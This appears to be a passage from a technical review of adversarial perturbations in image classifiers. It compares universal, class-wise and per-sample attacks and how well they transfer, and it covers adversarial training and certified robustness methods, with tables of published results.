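The share of attacks that count as bugs at small budgets depends heavily on the score limit. Suppose the attacked network and all four copies give an image a 55% probability of being a cat and 45% of being a dog, and the attack reverses these numbers. Every network changes its label, so model transfer is perfect. But the probabilities change so little that the score is only about 0.085, if ordinary cats and dogs are as far apart as possible. With a limit of 0.10, this attack would count as a bug. Attacks at 1/255 probably succeed mostly on images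 close to a decision boundary, so some of the 64.3% may be like this. The 23.1% with scores below 0.01 are more convincing as bugs.

In a separate experiment, Crawford and colleagues tested whether the distinction corresponds to anything besides transfer. The network had been trained on images that were randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and changed in colour, which encourages it to use features that survive such changes. The researchers made two sets of targeted adversarial images with a budget of 16/255, one with ordinary PGD and one with Nakkiran's method, and then altered them in the same ways.

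| Adversarial images | Target label before | Target label after | Original label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100.0% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Ordinary adversarial images nearly always kept their target label, while most of the non-transferring ones went back to their original label. Plots of the loss around individual images suggest that this is because non-transferring images sit in narrow dips, where small changes of any kind undo the attack. The loss around an ordinary adversarial image resembles the loss around a natural image.

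The 95.1% is compatible with the shift test of Park and colleagues, in which per-sample perturbations soon stopped working. Park and colleagues moved only the pattern, while Crawford and colleagues altered the image and the pattern together. A per-sample perturbation can therefore depend on its exact position relative to one image and still produce a stable result with that image. We would expect this if the image and the pattern together form the feature that the network detects.

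The comparison involves two extreme groups, and Crawford and colleagues think most adversarial images lie on a continuum between them. They also warn that their measure may not work when networks trained from different starting weights vary a lot in performance.

### Interference between overlapping features

Stevinson and colleagues suggest that an attack can use real features and still depend on how a particular network stores them. In their explanation, features overlap inside the network, which is called superposition, so changing one feature also changes the scores of others.

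Suppose a network stores evidence for cats, dogs and ships in a layer with two dimensions. The "cat" and "dog" directions are at right angles, and the "ship" direction is at 45 degrees to "dog" and 135 degrees to "cat". Adding 0.1 of ship evidence then raises the dog score by 0.07 and lowers the cat score by 0.07. An attacker can therefore make the network classify a cat as a dog by adding faint traces of ships to the image.

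A second network might store "ship" in the opposite direction. The same change would then lower the dog score and raise the cat score, so the attack would fail on that network. In the first network, the change still works on every cat image whose scores are close enough. It would therefore pass a test of transfer between images even though it is specific to one model.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task, where they could calculate the best perturbation from the network's weights. PGD found almost the same perturbation (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, so that no features had to overlap, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

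They then varied which features occurred together in the training data. When features were independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When features occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of co-occurrence linked all the features, the networks arranged them almost identically and 98% of attacks transferred. If this account is right, models share attacks to the extent that their training data force them to arrange features in the same way.

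Real image collections seem to determine much of this structure. In vision transformers trained on four collections, the overlaps between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across different starting weights. This suggests attacks should often transfer, although the transfer rates above were measured only on the artificial task.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains the retraining test in a similar way. If an attack consists of many small changes to useful features, a new network can learn something useful from it, even though most of the changes look unrelated to the target. This would also explain why the perturbations look like noise.

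Gorton and Lewis found that PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last group of layers of a ResNet-18. They counted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden values down into a small number of active features. An autoencoder may also activate more features on any input unlike those it was trained on, so the increase is only suggestive. They add that they cannot directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they cannot say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and allow for other causes.

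The account also doesn't explain why per-sample perturbations transferred better than universal ones in the experiments of Park and colleagues. In the artificial linear network, per-sample and class-wise perturbations are the same, so they should transfer between models equally well. The observed difference must come from something the linear network lacks, such as features that depend on the rest of the image.

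### Image transfer against model transfer

A perturbation can work on other images, on other models, on both or on neither. The table gives examples of each combination.

| | Fools other models | Rarely fools other models |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on other images** | Many universal patterns for ImageNet networks; the sine waves of Qin and colleagues | A universal pattern for CLIP that failed on ALBEF; attacks on linear networks with different feature arrangements |
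| **Rarely works on other images** | Ordinary per-sample PGD perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |

Universal patterns vary in how well they transfer between models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their patterns on five other ImageNet networks, and the fooling rates ranged from 39.2% to 74.0%. The highest rates were between networks with similar designs. A pattern made for VGG-19 changed the labels of at least 53.6% of images on each of the other networks. But when Zhang, Bai and Huang tested a universal pattern for CLIP on ALBEF, it rarely worked.

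A universal pattern can work on nearly every image and still reflect accidents of one network's training, so it can help to identify the network it came from. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) aimed to detect stolen models, which a thief trains on another model's outputs. It compared the patterns of an original network with those of stolen copies and of networks trained independently on the same data. On small pictures of clothes, the stolen copies' patterns had much the same main directions as the original's. The independent networks' patterns followed those directions only loosely and, by the paper's measure, differed from the original's three times as much as the stolen copies' did.

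Class-wise patterns work on many images by design, so they belong in the upper row. It is less clear which column they belong in. In Park and colleagues' retraining test, a new network learned about as little from them as from universal patterns, which suggests that class-wise patterns also transfer less well between models than per-sample perturbations.

Ordinary per-sample perturbations belong in the lower left cell, although the evidence comes from separate experiments. In the tissue study, they had little effect on other images. In Nakkiran's experiments, a new network often assigned images with their own PGD perturbations to the target class. Nakkiran did not add his perturbations that failed to transfer between networks to other images. Their place in the lower row is an inference from how they work: each is fitted to a single image and exploits a narrow dip in the loss, so it is unlikely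 to transfer to other images.

Failed transfer to other images therefore shows that a perturbation's effect depends on the image, provided that the test controls for noise, budget and margins. It is not evidence that the perturbation exploits a quirk of one model, because the perturbations that fail on other images include both ordinary ones, which often fool other models, and Nakkiran's, which almost never do.

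To test whether a perturbation is a quirk of one model, an experimenter has to keep it on its own image and give the perturbed image to independently trained networks. Even then, it can fail to transfer for other reasons. The new network may have a wider margin on that image, or it may have been trained by a different method, such as self-supervised instead of supervised learning. It is therefore best to use several networks with the same design, data and training method, and to record changes in their probabilities as well as their labels.

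Crawford and colleagues mention an easier check that uses only the attacked network. The experimenter flips, crops or rotates the perturbed image and sees whether the network still gives the wrong label. This works only if the network was trained on images changed in these ways, and the result depends on how strong the changes are.

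## Does protection against one kind protect against the other?

Protection against per-sample perturbations also protects against universal ones. If a network labels an image correctly under every perturbation within a budget, it also does so under any universal pattern within that budget, because the pattern is one of those perturbations. Protection against universal patterns does not guarantee protection against per-sample perturbations. In the model that multiplies two pixel values, the best universal pattern leaves one of the two images correctly labelled, while per-sample perturbations leave neither. Protection against class-wise patterns also covers universal patterns, but not per-sample perturbations.

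The meaning of a reported robustness figure depends on which kind of perturbation it covers. If a network provably gets 60% of images right under every per-sample perturbation of up to 8 levels, no universal pattern of 8 levels can reduce its accuracy below 60%. But if 60% is its lowest accuracy under any universal pattern of that size, its accuracy under per-sample attack could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

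The budgets also have to match. Shafahi and colleagues point out that defences against per-sample perturbations on ImageNet concentrate on small budgets, because tiny perturbations already fool ordinary networks. A guarantee for perturbations of up to 2 levels doesn't cover a universal attack with the usual budget of 10.

### What an attack can and cannot establish

Most published figures come from attacks, which can miss harmful perturbations, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8 levels. The table gives each version's accuracy. FGSM is the one-step fast gradient sign method.

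| Trained on | Clean images | Universal attack | Per-sample FGSM | Per-sample PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.2% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Per-sample FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-sample PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| Universal patterns | 93.5% | 91.8% | 37.3% | 17.2% |

In the second row, the network was right 95.2% of the time under a per-sample attack but only 51.0% under a universal one, because the per-sample attack, FGSM, was too weak to find the perturbations that PGD found. Per-sample accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under universal attacks only if the per-sample attack was close to the best possible.

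The last row shows that accuracy under universal attack implies little about accuracy under per-sample attack. Shafahi and colleagues also trained a version that used a different optimiser, ADAM, to update its universal pattern. It did almost as well under universal attack, at 91.6%, but its accuracy under per-sample PGD was only 2.6%.

Training on per-sample PGD protected well against both per-sample and universal perturbations. Universal patterns lowered that network's accuracy by only about 1 point, compared with 1.7 points for the network trained on universal patterns. The second network was still more accurate under universal attack because its clean accuracy was much higher. The main reasons to train specifically against universal patterns are therefore to keep clean accuracy and save computation.

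### Training on a fixed set of patterns

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were the first to attempt a defence. They computed ten patterns for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes over the data. They left a random half of the training images clean and added one of the ten patterns to each of the others, using the smallest strength that fooled the network on that image.

A new universal pattern computed for the retrained network fooled 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7%. After a second round with ten new patterns, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

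Mummadi and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to patterns that stay fixed during training. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, this defence gave a worse combination of clean accuracy and robustness than ordinary per-sample adversarial training. It also took 3,118 seconds per pass over the data, compared with 189 for per-sample training.

### Computing the patterns during training

Adversarial training updates the perturbations as the network changes. For each batch of images, an inner step searches for perturbations that raise the loss, and an outer step adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The main methods differ in the inner step, which the table describes for a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images.

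| Method | Perturbations in use | Inner step |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sample | 128, one per image | Several PGD steps, starting afresh for each batch |
| Shared, in groups of 64 | 2, one per group | Several PGD steps, starting afresh for each batch |
| Universal | 1 | One step, continuing from the previous batch |
| Class-wise | 10, one per class | One step, continuing from the previous batch |

Training against per-sample perturbations lowers a loss that is at least as high as the loss from universal perturbations, so it protects against universal ones indirectly. Mummadi and colleagues proposed shared training, which fits each perturbation to a group of images, such as 64. The resulting loss is usually much closer to the universal one. The perturbation need not work on images outside the group, so finding it takes no more compute than finding per-sample perturbations.

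Shafahi and colleagues removed the repeated search. They keep one pattern throughout training. After each update of the weights, they move every value in the pattern by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the batch's average loss, then clip the result. Their method takes twice the computation of ordinary training and about a quarter of the computation of per-sample training with seven PGD steps.

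A cheaper version computes the gradients for the weights and the pattern in the same pass, at almost no extra cost. On CIFAR-10 this lowered accuracy under universal attack from 91.8% to 86.1%. The loss was larger on ImageNet, where they trained AlexNet with a budget of 10:

| Training | Clean images | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

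Benz and colleagues noticed that a universal pattern harms some classes more than others. One pattern for CIFAR-10 lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on every class except "bird", and networks trained on a single pattern stayed relatively weak on birds, cats, deer and dogs. They therefore keep a separate pattern for each class during training, which gives the network more varied perturbations to learn from. They also use the single-pass shortcut, so the method takes little more computation than ordinary training.

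The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8.

| Training | Clean images | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 20.9% |
| Per-sample PGD | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| Universal | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| Class-wise | 93.6% | 93.0% |

On a wide residual network, Benz and colleagues' class-wise training reached 94.8% accuracy under universal attack. That is 5 points above their own implementation of universal training but only 3 points above the best result Shafahi and colleagues had published, so part of the 5-point gap may come from the reimplementation. Benz and colleagues don't report accuracy under per-sample attack or under class-wise patterns fitted to the finished network. Both attacks are at least as strong as the universal one, so accuracy under either could be lower than 94.8%.

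*Class balanced universal perturbations for adversarial training* (2023) describes a later method that is also meant to produce more varied directions, using universal patterns that affect the classes more evenly.

### How large a pattern each network withstands

Mummadi and colleagues found that a universal pattern needed a budget of 14.9 levels to make an ordinary ResNet-20 wrong on 75% of CIFAR-10 images. Shared training raised this budget to 22.7 without reducing clean accuracy, and to 44.1 with a drop in clean accuracy from 93.3% to about 90%. At the same clean accuracy, the budgets were about 5 levels lower with per-sample training.

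On 200 ImageNet classes, shared training raised the budget from 8.4 to 25.6 levels, a size at which patterns are plainly visible, while clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. The patterns also no longer sent nearly all images to one wrong class, as they had on the undefended network, so dominant labels depend on how a network was trained.

The clearest evidence of a trade-off between the two kinds of protection comes from experiments on street scenes. Mummadi and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel of a photograph with a category such as road, car or vegetation, and chose two defended networks that performed about equally well on clean images. The attacker tried to make the network output the labels of one unrelated scene. The table gives the smallest budget, in levels, at which the attack made 95% of pixels match those labels.

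| Training | Per-image attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 19.9 |
| Per-sample | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Compared with per-sample training, shared training nearly doubled the perturbation budget a universal attacker needs but roughly halved the budget a per-image attacker needs. It still protected against both attacks better than ordinary training did.

Their explanation relies on the masking effect, in which a perturbation fitted to one image can erase structure in it, while a universal perturbation can only add structure. A network trained on universal perturbations learns to ignore added structure but rarely encounters erased structure. They illustrate this with one pair of perturbations but do not measure it. The two networks were also trained with different budgets, 8 levels for per-sample perturbations and 30 for universal ones, which could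 account for some of the difference.

These figures come from small images or networks from 2016 and earlier, but the one-way relation holds for any network.

### Proving that no universal pattern works

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

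Certificates for single images are easier to compute and remain valid against universal patterns, but they are too pessimistic because they allow for a different worst perturbation on each image. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, point out that if each of two images can be fooled by some perturbation, checking them separately cannot prove that no single perturbation fools both.

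The model that multiplies two pixel values shows what a joint check adds. With images A (1, 0.1) and B (−1, −0.1) and a budget of 0.2, as before, a perturbation (d₁, d₂) gives the scores

A: 0.1 + 0.1d₁ + d₂ + d₁d₂

B: 0.1 − 0.1d₁ − d₂ + d₁d₂

The term d₁d₂ can never be lower than −0.04. Replacing it with −0.04 gives a simple linear lower bound for each score:

A: 0.06 + 0.1d₁ + d₂

B: 0.06 − 0.1d₁ − d₂

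Taken separately, each bound can fall to −0.16, so neither image is certified and the certified accuracy is 0%. But the two bounds always add up to 0.12, so no single perturbation can make both negative, and at least one image stays correctly classified. The joint certificate is therefore 50%, which is also the true worst-case accuracy.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, built the first certification method of this kind for neural networks. It works in two stages:

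1. For each image and each wrong class, compute a linear lower bound a·δ + b on the gap between the right logit and the wrong one. The bound must hold for every δ within the budget.
2. Search for the one δ that leaves the fewest images with all their bounds above zero. That number, divided by the number of images, is the certified accuracy.

The search uses mixed integer linear programming, which finds the exact optimum of a linear problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. For 100 images and ten classes, it needs 1,000 such variables, regardless of the network's size. Describing the whole network exactly would also require them for its neurons, which quickly becomes unmanageable.

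The table compares certificates from separate and joint analysis, using 100 images at a time and averaging over three runs.

| Network and data | Budget | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| Four-layer network, MNIST, adversarially trained | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 1/255 | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 3/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

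Joint analysis added up to about 13 points, but it can't make up for linear bounds that are too loose, as the last row shows. The certificate also covers only the images in the batch. Zeng and colleagues derive a correction for new images, and this correction shrinks as the batch grows. Using 1,000 MNIST images, they showed with at least 90% confidence that a four-layer network's accuracy on new images would stay above 84.7% under any universal pattern within a budget of 6/255.

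Banerjee and Singh's method, RACoon, tightens the bounds themselves. Many networks contain units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier can bound such a unit from below by a straight line through zero with any slope between 0 and 1. Earlier methods chose the slopes for each image separately, but RACoon chooses them for all the images together to suit the shared perturbation. For one MNIST network with ordinary training, the certified accuracy was 38.5% with separate analysis, 48.0% with the method of Zeng and colleagues, and 54.0% with RACoon. For a network trained to be easy to certify, the figures were 74.5%, 75.0% and 89.0%.

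Later work splits the problem into cases, for instance by whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, and bounds each one. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes an early method, RABBit, that does this for universal perturbations by splitting on individual neurons. The paper argues that splitting on the difference between a neuron's values in two runs of the network would be more efficient, but applies this to a different property, global robustness.

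### Training a network to earn the certificate

A network that resists universal attacks may still have almost no certified robustness. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean images | Certified universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sample PGD | 87.3% | 0.0% |
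| Universal | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| Class-wise | 94.9% | 1.5% |
| SABR, certified per-sample training | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| CITRUS, certified universal training | 63.1% | 39.9% |

The class-wise network kept 94.8% accuracy under attack, while the certificate guarantees only 1.5%. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these figures and is probably much closer to 94.8%, because the verifier can fail to prove robustness that the network has. It also analyses images in groups of five, which in effect lets the attacker use a different pattern for each group.

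CITRUS, Xu and Singh's training method, resembles a transfer test. For each batch, it computes a per-sample perturbation for every image and adds it to the other images. It then trains the network to label those images correctly throughout a small region around each perturbed image. Xu and Singh reason that a universal pattern has to fool at least two images, so training need not defend against a perturbation that fools only its own image.

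When Xu and Singh also trained each image on its own perturbation, clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while certified universal accuracy barely changed, from 39.9% to 40.1%. On this measure, protecting images from their own perturbations adds almost no protection against universal ones. Xu and Singh warn that a network trained this way could give a false sense of security wherever per-sample attacks are feasible.

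### Which attack to defend against

Which kind of robustness matters depends on what the attacker has when computing the perturbation. Someone who uploads a picture to a content filter has the exact image and as much time as needed, so per-sample robustness matters. An attacker might instead know that a camera will see a particular road sign, for example, but not know the exact frame. That attacker could prepare a class-wise pattern.

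Universal robustness is the right measure if the attacker has to choose a pattern before the images exist, as with an overlay on a camera. Mummadi and colleagues assume that such an attacker knows the network completely and has similar images to develop the pattern with, but not the images it will be added to.

Attackers can be limited by time as well as by knowledge. In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker jams a receiver that identifies types of radio signal. To fit a perturbation to each signal, the attacker would have to decode the transmission and compute a response instantly, but a universal perturbation can be prepared in advance. The proposed defence rejects any signal that its classifier cannot assign to a type with a high enough score. When the jamming was as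 strong as the background noise, accuracy was almost 20 percentage points higher than without the defence, even though the attacker knew about it. The defence also rejected 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise have identified correctly.

An attacker may also lack access to the network. Shafahi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against universal perturbations, then attacked it with per-sample perturbations computed on other networks. Its accuracy was 90.0% when the perturbations came from an ordinary network and 70.4% when they came from one trained on per-sample PGD, but 17.2% when the attacker used the network itself. Training against universal perturbations can therefore seem to protect well against per-sample attacks as long as attackers don't have the model.
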